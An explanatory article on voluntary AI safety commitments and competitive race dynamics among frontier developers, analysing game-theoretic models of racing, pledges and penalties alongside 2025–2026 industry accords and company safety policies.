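# Voluntary safety standards and the race between AI developers

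## Who the developers are and what they have promised

A voluntary standard in artificial intelligence (AI) is a published set of safety requirements that a developer adopts although no law requires it to. Most of the companies that build the strongest AI models have adopted several since 2023. They wrote some for themselves and signed others together, usually at a government's invitation. The requirements cover areas such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, protecting it from theft and letting outsiders check the work.

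OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, set out the reason for wanting such standards before the standards existed, in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). Each company might prefer to release only safe systems but feel unable to, because a competitor could reach the market first. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, the makers of a very capable image-recognition model have not tested it adequately in the real world but go ahead anyway because they fear a competitor will beat them in their niche. This is an example of race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster or take more risk because it expects its rivals to do so. Whether published promises can relieve that pressure became a practical question in late 2026, when the heads of several of these companies said publicly that they wanted to go slower.

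### The companies and the gaps between them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026) puts four American companies at the top: OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), which some reports now call SpaceXAI. Meta and Microsoft also train large models, and *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios column reprinted by Ya Libnan, counts Microsoft among the top laboratories. Nvidia has signed a safety accord alongside several of these companies, though its main business is making the chips they use for training. China has its own developers, of which DeepSeek is perhaps the best known abroad. The group has no exact boundary, and a company can drop out of it if its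 models stop improving while others advance.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei runs one of the competing companies and has policies to advocate, so his estimates may not be impartial, but they are useful evidence of what a developer believes when it decides whether to wait.

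A lead of a few months matters first of all for revenue, because the company with the best model can sell something its competitors cannot match until one of them catches up. Anthropic's share prospectus, as quoted in the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Prospectuses list many risks that never materialize, so the warning is weak evidence of an actual loss. The same post reports a more specific admission by Amodei, who wrote that Anthropic's decision to hold back its model Mythos from February to June 2026 had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

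The developers also face pressure from investors. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, which WPXI reported as the largest initial public offering on record. Martin wrote in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just said that safety concerns would delay his company's offering. AI stocks fell that week, after the companies' leaders had called for a slowdown. Martin thinks the market's reaction gives even executives who sincerely want to slow down a strong incentive not to.

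The newest reason is that developers now use their models to build the next ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, chiefly because of its growing ability to do this work. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form AI systems would produce their successors with little or no human involvement. Some outside evidence for the acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the change, WPXI reports. Well-specified tasks are only part of research, so the estimate doesn't show that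 all of Anthropic's work is moving twice as fast. Still, if a better model speeds up work on its successor, a developer that waits six weeks to build one also delays the help it would get with the next, so a small lead could grow.

Amodei gives another reason for keeping a lead, which applies only to developers that care about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice pushes others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. He thinks this works better for a company in the lead, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that drawing rivals into the race to develop AI as well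 as the Race to the Top is worthwhile if Anthropic's own practice is still inadequate. Both writers agree that a company can set an example without being first, which weakens the safety argument for keeping a lead but not the commercial ones.

### Laws, industry standards and company policies

A law binds a company whether or not the company agrees to it, and the state can punish violations. For example, California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

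*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) defines standards as commonly agreed ways of doing something. Technical standards specify a product or a test, such as the specification for USB-C connectors, while management standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, specify how an organisation should run itself. Most of AI developers' safety promises resemble management standards, since they concern who checks a model, when, and with what power to stop it. Standards are usually developed through deliberation in a dedicated body, and companies adopt them mainly because the market rewards it. Mueller and Yoo also distinguish standards from the many lists of ethical principles for AI, because they think words like "fairness" and "accountability" give an engineer very little instruction.

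Frontier developers do not yet have a standards body with that role. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on one modelled on the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

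A safety framework is narrower. It is one company's published policy on which safeguards it will have in place at each level of model capability. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Each company writes its own policy and can change it alone. But one firm's practice can become the norm if enough others adopt it, as Mueller and Yoo note of CUDA, Nvidia's computing platform. Something similar happened with safety frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published theirs by May 2024, though imitation may not be the whole explanation, since governments were asking for such frameworks by then.

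A company can be subject to both a law and its own framework on the same matter, and the two texts may differ. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. He reads the first as a submission for the law and the second as the one "for real".

Companies choose whether to adopt a voluntary standard, but its requirements can still be strict and governments can still be involved. For example, the White House Accord of September 2026 created no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). By December officials were meeting the signatories and announcing dates, including 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026),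 though a company that misses that date breaks no law.

"Voluntary" means that a company may decline to join a standard and, in most cases, may later leave it or amend its promise. Breaking a promise can still have consequences, because customers, staff and investors may react. Tech Trenches also points out that a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, so a safety claim there carries more weight than the same claim in a blog post.

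### What the promises contain

Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risk: testing, misuse filters, monitoring and protection against theft. For instance, Tech Trenches reports that in late 2026 Anthropic was withholding some newer models from general release until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse.

Safety frameworks tie safeguards to capabilities through if-then commitments, promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will not train or release it without safeguard Y". Anthropic made an early commitment of this kind in its 2023 policy. If access to a model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, the company would not release it without much stronger protection against misuse and theft. If-then commitments appeal to developers because they can promise demanding measures in advance and only have to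 carry them out if the capability arrives.

Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds with weaker ones. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Readers can see such a clause as candour about race dynamics or as a way out of the promise, depending largely on its exact wording.

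An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with close to an employee's access. Amodei proposed the arrangement in September 2026, citing bank supervisors who work among a bank's staff, and committed Anthropic to it. Altman said OpenAI would follow. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). thezvi thinks the access given so far falls short of an employee's, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

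Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Anthropic is trying a modest version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains. The rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement, and the company can still sell its existing products during that time.

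The table gives the main instruments in order of date.

| Date | Instrument | Who | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Seven companies at first, sixteen a year later | Test models before release, protect them against theft, share information about risks |
| From September 2023 | Company safety frameworks | Each developer for itself | Safeguards that rise with a model's capability |
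| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Sixteen companies at first | Publish a safety framework; hold back a model if its risks cannot be kept within set limits |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that choose to sign | Detailed measures that help a signatory show compliance with the EU's AI Act |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee |
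| 30 November 2026 | Proposals by Anthropic and OpenAI | No other company bound | A law with audits and waiting periods (Anthropic); shared safety standards and limits on capability (OpenAI) |

Apple became the sixteenth company to join the 2023 commitments, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The signatories of the Seoul commitments jointly promised that each would write a framework, but every company still sets its own limits. The Accord similarly names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and its signatories agreed to keep meeting to work out standards. By Mueller and Yoo's test, it therefore lies between a list of principles and a standard. Of the November proposals, Amodei's is mainly a request for legislation, while OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offers a starting point for safety standards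 shared by developers.

### Two things a commitment might do

Defection means breaking a shared standard, or staying outside it, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. The first part of the question is whether a public commitment raises the penalty for defection. In some industries, breaking a standard makes the product less useful. OpenAI noted in 2019 that a manufacturer that departs from the USB standard gains little because its connectors will not work with most devices. A poorly tested AI model, however, may suit customers just as well as a thoroughly tested one, at least until something goes wrong, so the penalty has to come from people who notice the breach and care about it.

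The second part is whether a shared commitment makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's example was lead-free solder. Once electronics makers needed it to sell in the European Union, a firm that switched had little to fear there from one that did not. A law provided that protection, and how much of it a voluntary standard can provide is an open question. The developers plainly want it. Business Standard reports that OpenAI says its pause in training and evaluation in September 2026 hurt it competitively, and that it has asked for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose ground to faster ones.

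A company acting alone can make its own safety promise harder to break without making caution less of a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic may embarrass itself if it breaks its 14-day rule, but the rule doesn't slow OpenAI or Google during those 14 days. Caution puts a developer at less of a disadvantage only if its rivals are cautious too, and the developer can count on that only if it has some reason to believe their promises.

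## Why a developer that prefers caution may still race

A developer that wants to be careful has to consider what happens to it if its rival isn't. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this choice as a race between two companies. The paper later adds binding safety pledges, but the race without them explains how both companies can take a risk even though each would prefer that neither did.

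### A race between two companies

Each company works through a series of steps towards a large prize, such as dominance of a market. A cautious company follows safety precautions at every step, while a racing company skips them and moves s times as fast. Whoever finishes first takes the prize, and companies that finish together share it equally. A racing company avoids causing a disaster with probability p, and otherwise loses everything it has gained.

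These payoffs leave out the small amounts that companies earn and spend on precautions at each step. In the paper's main example, these amounts never exceed 2.4 per step, against a prize worth 100 per step, so leaving them out changes almost nothing. With the prize per step as the unit, two cautious companies get 1/2 each. If only one company races, the cautious company gets nothing and the racing company expects ps, because it collects the prize s times as fast but keeps it only with probability p. Two racing companies expect ps/2 each. The table uses the paper's value of 1.5 for s, which means a racing company moves 50% faster than a cautious one.

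| Risk of disaster | Both cautious | Cautious, rival races | Racing, rival cautious | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

When the risk is below 33%, two racing companies do better than two cautious ones, and Han and colleagues think nobody should discourage risk-taking in that range. But they count only the companies' own gains, not harm to the public, so 33% is not an estimate of how much danger society should accept.

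When the risk is between 33% and 67%, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced. At a risk of 50%, a company with a cautious rival gets 0.75 by racing and 0.50 by being cautious. If its rival races, it gets 0.38 by racing and nothing by being cautious. So both race and get 0.38 each, though they would each get 0.50 if both were cautious.

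Above a risk of 67%, the companies face an assurance game, in which each side prefers caution if it is confident enough that the other will be cautious too. At a risk of 75%, racing against a cautious rival brings only 0.38, so a company would rather be cautious too, but it would still race if its rival did. Caution gains it 1/2 − ps if the rival is cautious and loses it ps/2 if the rival races. If q is the probability that the rival is cautious, caution is the better choice when q is greater than ps/(1 − ps). This threshold is 60% at a risk of 75% and 18% at a risk of 90%.

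The paper does not give the division at 67% or the formula for q, but both follow from its payoff matrix. Han and colleagues instead examine which behaviour would spread if companies tended to copy the more successful ones. They find that racing spreads up to a risk of 78%, where the required confidence is exactly 50%. Their "dilemma zone", from 33% to 78%, therefore includes all of the prisoner's dilemma and the lower end of the assurance game.

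These percentages depend heavily on the details of the game, so the order of the situations is more useful than the exact boundaries between them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a similar game in which two racing players finish no sooner than two cautious ones. Two cautious players expect a total of 59, and two racing players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. The pair therefore does better with caution once the risk of disaster passes about 13%.

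### Penalties and reassurance

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that knows for certain that its rival will be cautious still gains 0.25 by racing at a risk of 50%. Only a change in the payoffs will stop it from racing, such as a penalty of more than 0.25, or more than 0.38 if the rival is also racing.

In the assurance game, the companies may not need a penalty to choose caution. Two companies that both prefer caution at a risk of 75% will still race if each thinks the other is no more than 50% likely to be cautious. Evidence that raises each company's confidence in the other's caution above 60% is enough to prevent the race. A penalty worth a tenth of the prize lowers the required confidence from 60% to 28%.

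A standard that relies on reassurance is probably easier to agree on, since companies have little authority to punish one another, but it is also easier to get wrong. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the assurance game, but the reverse is not true. Two companies may also disagree about which game they are playing. If one puts the risk at 75% and the other at 50%, the first needs reassurance, while the second will race however much reassurance it gets. The paper lists such disagreement about risk among the things that make cooperation harder, because the cautious company can see that its rival is less worried about the risk.

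Their paper, which the three wrote at OpenAI, sets out the general rule behind these examples. Let q again be the probability that the other company cooperates, meaning that it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety. A company should cooperate if qa + (1 − q)b is greater than qc + (1 − q)d, where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. Each of the five letters gives a condition that favours cooperation:

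- High trust (a higher q). A developer can build trust by publishing what it spends on safety, for example, or by working with rivals on tests.
- Shared upside (a higher a). Customers who pay more for safe systems raise the value of mutual caution.
- Low exposure (a higher b). The cautious company loses less when its rival breaks ranks.
- Low advantage (a lower c). Fines and liability reduce the gain from breaking ranks, and cheaper precautions reduce the temptation to skip them.
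- Shared downside (a lower d). An accident that damages trust in the whole industry makes a general race less attractive to everyone in it.

A public commitment can lower the advantage of defecting by punishing it, or lower a cautious company's exposure by making caution less of a competitive handicap. Either can also raise trust, because a company that sees its rival's incentives improve has more reason to expect the rival to be cautious. Askell and colleagues warn that trust can spiral downwards in the same way, and they think some forgiveness is useful so that a misunderstanding or a single lapse does not set off a general race. Companies that cooperate in their sense can still compete on everything except the level of safety.

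One objection is that drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues answer that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. Han and colleagues similarly argue that a vaccine developer must show evidence of safety before it can profit, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually deploy its system without doing so. The pressure to cut corners therefore comes from competition in a market where sellers lose little by being careless.

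### More rivals, more hostility, more information

In practice a company can also cut its precautions slightly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models this. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

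Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

In the model's Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The easiest case to follow is when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team gives up a little safety, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth the level of enmity, e, multiplied by the safety level. But with n teams, the team would have won one time in n anyway, and lowering safety makes those wins more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level is μ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows.

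The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas with μ = 2, which means the gap in capability between the strongest and weakest possible teams counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if no capability is known | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if every team knows all |
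|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The effect of hostility is the easiest to act on. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 promise by OpenAI that would reduce hostility in this sense. OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to human-level general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

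Knowing rivals' capabilities can increase the risk. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team with a long lead can keep them. But when capability has little effect on who wins and enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk if capability matters enough, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams.

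Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) are less pessimistic about information. In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, they model states racing for a military technology and conclude that public information can be less risky than private information. Rivals who discover that they are far apart may compete less, but rivals who discover that they are close may drastically cut safety to win. Frontier developers are usually only months apart, so they are more likely to discover that they are close, which is the more dangerous case.

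Both results concern knowledge of what rivals can do, whereas the assurance game depends on knowledge of how careful they are, so neither is an argument against publishing safeguards. But under a safety framework, a developer that announces stricter safeguards because a model has crossed a capability threshold reassures its rivals about its caution and also tells them how far ahead it is.

Sometimes the laggard is more tempted to gamble than the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models two states that may deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks, which both share. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone until it catches up. But a very hostile laggard that is nearly as capable as the leader cuts corners on safety to try to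 gain the advantage, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. So a close race can be safer, contrary to what one would expect from the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* reports a similar pattern from an experiment with an idealised race.

Companies competing for customers may be less hostile than rival states, but several developers are close enough to the lead that taking a risk could put them ahead. A standard that binds only the leaders would not cover them. The GovAI paper also warns of risk compensation, which means taking more risks because each one has become smaller. If competitors are holding back the most dangerous technologies, making those technologies safer can lead the competitors to deploy them, which offsets some or all of the safety benefit. A standard that requires better safeguards could have this effect on AI developers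 unless it also limits the risk that remains.

### Who pays for a disaster, and when the race ends

Han and colleagues assume that a disaster harms only the company that took the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) keeps that assumption in a related game with more than two companies. Armstrong and colleagues instead assume that a disaster harms everyone, which changes the problem considerably.

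Suppose that in Han and colleagues' race a disaster makes each company lose ten times the value of the prize, and that it is about as likely when one company races as when both do. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma only if the risk of disaster is between about 2% and 9%. Above that, a company would no longer want to race against a cautious rival, because it would suffer from the disaster itself. It would still race against a rival that was racing, since it would be exposed to the disaster either way. A large shared danger thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each company prefers caution only if it expects the other to be cautious.

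This is also the main point of dispute among writers on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most kinds of work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that racing risks catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race, and that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports a related argument by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who call the race between states a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. They reason that a race makes both great-power conflict and loss of control over AI more likely, so the only rational course is for both sides to show restraint.

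The argument is weaker for companies than for states. A company can lose no more than it owns, however many people a disaster harms, so it may give catastrophes too little weight, as Askell and colleagues note. A board that considered only shareholders could be in a prisoner's dilemma even if its staff, who would experience the disaster themselves, were in an assurance game. Some senior staff talk as though the shared danger mattered most. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

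Han and colleagues say that their model leads to the same qualitative conclusions with more players, but the temptation to defect grows. If the six signatories of the White House Accord were all cautious and shared the prize, each would get one sixth, while one that raced alone would still expect ps. If a disaster harms only the company that causes it, the prisoner's dilemma then extends from a risk of 33% to 89%, instead of ending at 67% as it does with two companies. Reassurance also becomes harder, because a company that is 90% sure that each of its five rivals will be cautious, and judges them independently, is only 59% sure that all five will be.

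In these models, the race also ends when somebody wins. Askell and colleagues think AI development may instead be a perpetual race, with companies trying to stay ahead but no finish line. They also doubt that being first is always an advantage, since a later company can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. A race that goes on for years should make cooperation easier, because a company that cheats one year may face retaliation the next, and one that keeps its word can earn trust. This can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble an assurance game.

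Very fast progress would undo much of that benefit, because a company that expects one lead to decide the race has little reason to worry about what happens afterward. Recursive self-improvement could therefore make developers less likely to cooperate, even though it is also a reason to want cooperation.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to Amodei's proposal for pacing. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a pause to maximum speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Under the paper's "pacing profile", a firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, both pause, unless they are already too far ahead of the research, in which case both race.

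The paper also finds an equilibrium in which the firms race. This equilibrium persists even when safety research moves at almost the maximum speed of development, at least under the paper's assumption about how danger grows with capability. If that assumption is right, better safety research will not by itself stop a race between firms that expect each other to race.

### Signs of the pressure in practice

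Reports about safety testing offer some evidence that competition changes what developers do. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, as Chivers (2025) relates in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which draws on the same report. One tester called the change reckless and thought OpenAI should be growing more cautious. Some researchers inside the company said it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety, and pointed to automated tools and tests on near-final versions of its models.

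Both articles rely on a single newspaper investigation. Automation may explain part of the cut in testing time, and a shorter test is not necessarily a worse one. City AM links the cut to OpenAI's effort to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, but it does not identify a rival's launch that led OpenAI to move up a particular release. The reports are good evidence that testing time fell sharply while competition was intense, but weaker evidence that competition caused the drop.

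In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a petition for Washington to back an international framework able to slow AI development. They said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma because a company that slows alone risks defeat, but that is also true in an assurance game. The difference is that in an assurance game, a company would slow down if all its rivals did. The petition suggests that many of the people who build the models would prefer to slow down in that case, though their employers may not.

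Developers can resist the pressure to race, as Anthropic's delay of Mythos and OpenAI's pause in training show. They seem to decide case by case how much of their lead they can spare. A model in which every company either always races or is always cautious does not capture this behaviour.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI said that it makes decisions about safety without knowing whether other developers hold themselves to comparable standards. The company was arguing for shared standards at the time, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty. Still, its complaint is about missing information, which matters a great deal in an assurance game but hardly at all in a prisoner's dilemma. If OpenAI means what it says, credible evidence of its rivals' caution could change its decisions even with no penalty for racing. But if it would take the lead whenever its rivals slowed down, the same evidence would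 only show it an opportunity to do so.

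## How a promise backed by a penalty changes the choice

A company has a reason to keep a safety promise if the penalty for breaking it, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds the gain from breaking it. In the two-company race described above, a company with a cautious rival gains 0.25 of the prize per step by racing at a 50% risk of disaster. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty must exceed 0.50 of the prize per step, which is all the company expected to earn by keeping its promise.

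| Risk of disaster | Gain from breaking the promise | Penalty needed at 50% detection | Penalty needed at 25% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The penalty has to be larger when the company itself believes the risk is smaller, because racing then looks more likely to benefit it. With a 50% chance of detection, a penalty of 0.60 would restrain a company that puts the risk at 50%, but not one that puts it at 40%. So restraining the developer that is most confident in its own systems takes the largest penalty, and that developer is probably also the least willing to agree to one.

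The penalty must also be larger if a company expects its rival to break the promise. At a risk of 50%, such a company gains 0.38 by racing, so the penalty must exceed 0.75 at the same chance of detection.

All these figures assume that the company can pay the fine. In the model, however, a disaster wipes out everything the racing company has earned, leaving it nothing to pay with. At a risk of 50%, the company would then pay only in the half of cases where it escapes disaster, so the fine has to exceed 1.00 instead of 0.50.

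### A pledge before the race

Han and colleagues add a stage before the race in which each company can pledge to be cautious at every step, or decline. The pledge takes effect only if both companies make it, so if either declines, both can race without punishment. Pledging costs a small amount per step.

If both companies have pledged to take precautions and one skips them, a sanction slows that company down. Either the rival imposes the sanction, which also slows the rival somewhat, or an outside institution does. The paper suggests the European Union or the United Nations for that role. In this model, whoever imposes the sanction can see a company's unsafe steps.

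The companies follow one of five strategies:

| Strategy | Pledges? | If both companies pledged | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing pledger | Yes | Cautious, and punishes a cheat | Races |
| Plain pledger | Yes | Cautious, but never punishes | Races |
| Cheat | Yes | Races | Races |
| Open racer | No | Does not apply | Races |
| Cautious outsider | No | Does not apply | Cautious |

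The paper simulates 100 companies that meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more. The prize is 10,000, and the race takes 100 steps at a cautious company's speed of 1. A punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. It also slows the punisher, by 0.3 in one set of simulations and by its full speed of 1 in another, which brings it to a standstill.

Below a risk of 33%, developers who race without pledging dominate. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, which runs from 33% to 78%, those who pledge and punish pledge-breakers dominate. At higher risks, those who act cautiously without pledging dominate. The order is the same whether punishment is a small or large burden on the punisher, but a large burden leaves more racing in the dilemma zone and allows some pledge-breakers to survive.

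Han and colleagues compare these results with a system that has no pledge stage, in which any company that races can be punished. At a risk of 60%, companies race less with the pledge for most combinations of the punishment's cost and its effect. At 75% and 90%, caution dominates under both systems, so the pledge makes little difference.

Much of the pledge's effect comes from what a pledger does when its rival declines. Unlike a company that is always cautious, the pledger then races. At a risk of 50%, this gives both companies an expected payoff of 0.38, compared with 0.50 each if they had made an agreement and kept it. Declining therefore leaves the rival worse off even without a penalty. The pledger also lowers its own exposure, because it commits to caution only if its rival does.

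At a risk of 50%, a company that pledges and then cheats expects a payoff of 0.75 per step against a plain pledger. Against a pledger that punishes, the result depends on how much punishing slows the punisher. If the punisher slows only to a speed of 0.7, it overtakes the cheat and wins the whole prize, so the cheat expects nothing. If the punisher slows much more, the cheat still wins, but it needs 198 steps instead of 67, and its expected payoff per step falls to about 0.25. These payoffs imply that cheating stops being worthwhile once more than a third of pledgers are willing to punish in the first case, or more than half in the second.

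Someone has to be willing to punish, though. While nobody cheats, a pledger that doesn't punish earns as much as one that does, and it benefits from the deterrent that others provide. An institution removes this temptation to leave punishment to others. Han and colleagues find similar outcomes when an institution punishes instead of the rival, but halving the institution's penalty weakens the results in the dilemma zone.

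### Why companies may decline

The option to decline the pledge is meant to protect risk-taking that benefits both companies, as racing does in this model when the risk is below 33%. If every company that races can be punished effectively and with little harm to the punisher, a cautious company can slow its rival down and take the prize. Caution then spreads even though both companies would have done better by racing, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. With a pledge stage before the race, a company that wants to race openly declines, the other races too, and both get the higher payoff.

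A regulator doesn't need to know how risky the technology is, because companies want the agreement when caution benefits them both and avoid it when it doesn't. Han and colleagues see this as the scheme's main attraction, since the risks of a new technology are often hard to estimate until many people use it.

The model leaves out harm to the public, so two developers could both decline to make the promise and expose other people to a risk that the developers find acceptable. Letting companies opt out is easier to defend for a product whose failure ruins its maker than for a frontier model that could help someone build a weapon.

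*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares punishment with reward in an earlier version of the race that has no pledge. Cautious companies can either punish racing rivals by slowing them down or reward cautious ones by speeding them up. Punishment might mean reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refusing to collaborate. Rewards might be shared knowledge or staff.

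Punishment in that paper works even when it slows the punisher as much as the target, because a cautious company facing a racer was going to lose the prize anyway and so gives up little by punishing. If each loses 1 unit of speed, the paper's payoffs imply that punishers have the advantage over racers once the risk reaches about 60%, whereas cautious companies that never punish need a risk of 78%. A punishment that stops the racer altogether extends the advantage down to a risk of 33%, which covers the whole dilemma zone.

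Rewards usually work less well than punishment in the dilemma zone. A company that accepts help and gives none always does better than one that gives it, so companies that give rewards stay rare. Rewards are more effective than punishment only when they are large and speed up the recipient much more than they slow the giver, for example when a company gives up 1.5 of its speed to add 3 to its rival's. But rewards have the advantage that they do not suppress racing in the low-risk zone. The paper therefore recommends rewards when nobody knows the risk and punishment when the risk is clearly high.

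### Promises without penalties

The pledges in Han and colleagues' model carry sanctions, so the results do not show that promises without sanctions work. Han and colleagues call sanctioning "essential" and describe their proposal as closer to enforceable law than to ordinary voluntary codes. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the White House Accord, by contrast, sets no penalties.

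In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise without a penalty fails even if everyone believes it, because racing is most profitable for a company when its rivals keep their promise not to race.

In an assurance game, two companies that believe each other's promises to be cautious have no reason to cheat. But these promises are hard to believe. A company that intends to race has a reason to make the same promise, because it also benefits when its rival is cautious. At a risk of 75%, its expected payoff is then 0.38 instead of 0.19.

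A promise is reassuring only if companies that intend to be cautious are more likely to make it than companies that intend to race. Suppose a company thinks its rival is 40% likely to be cautious, and will be cautious itself only if that probability rises to at least 60%. The rival's promise is enough only if cautious companies are at least 2.25 times as likely to make it as racing companies. A vague statement that any company could make without consequence probably fails this test, but a promise that would be expensive or embarrassing for a racing company to make has a better chance of passing.

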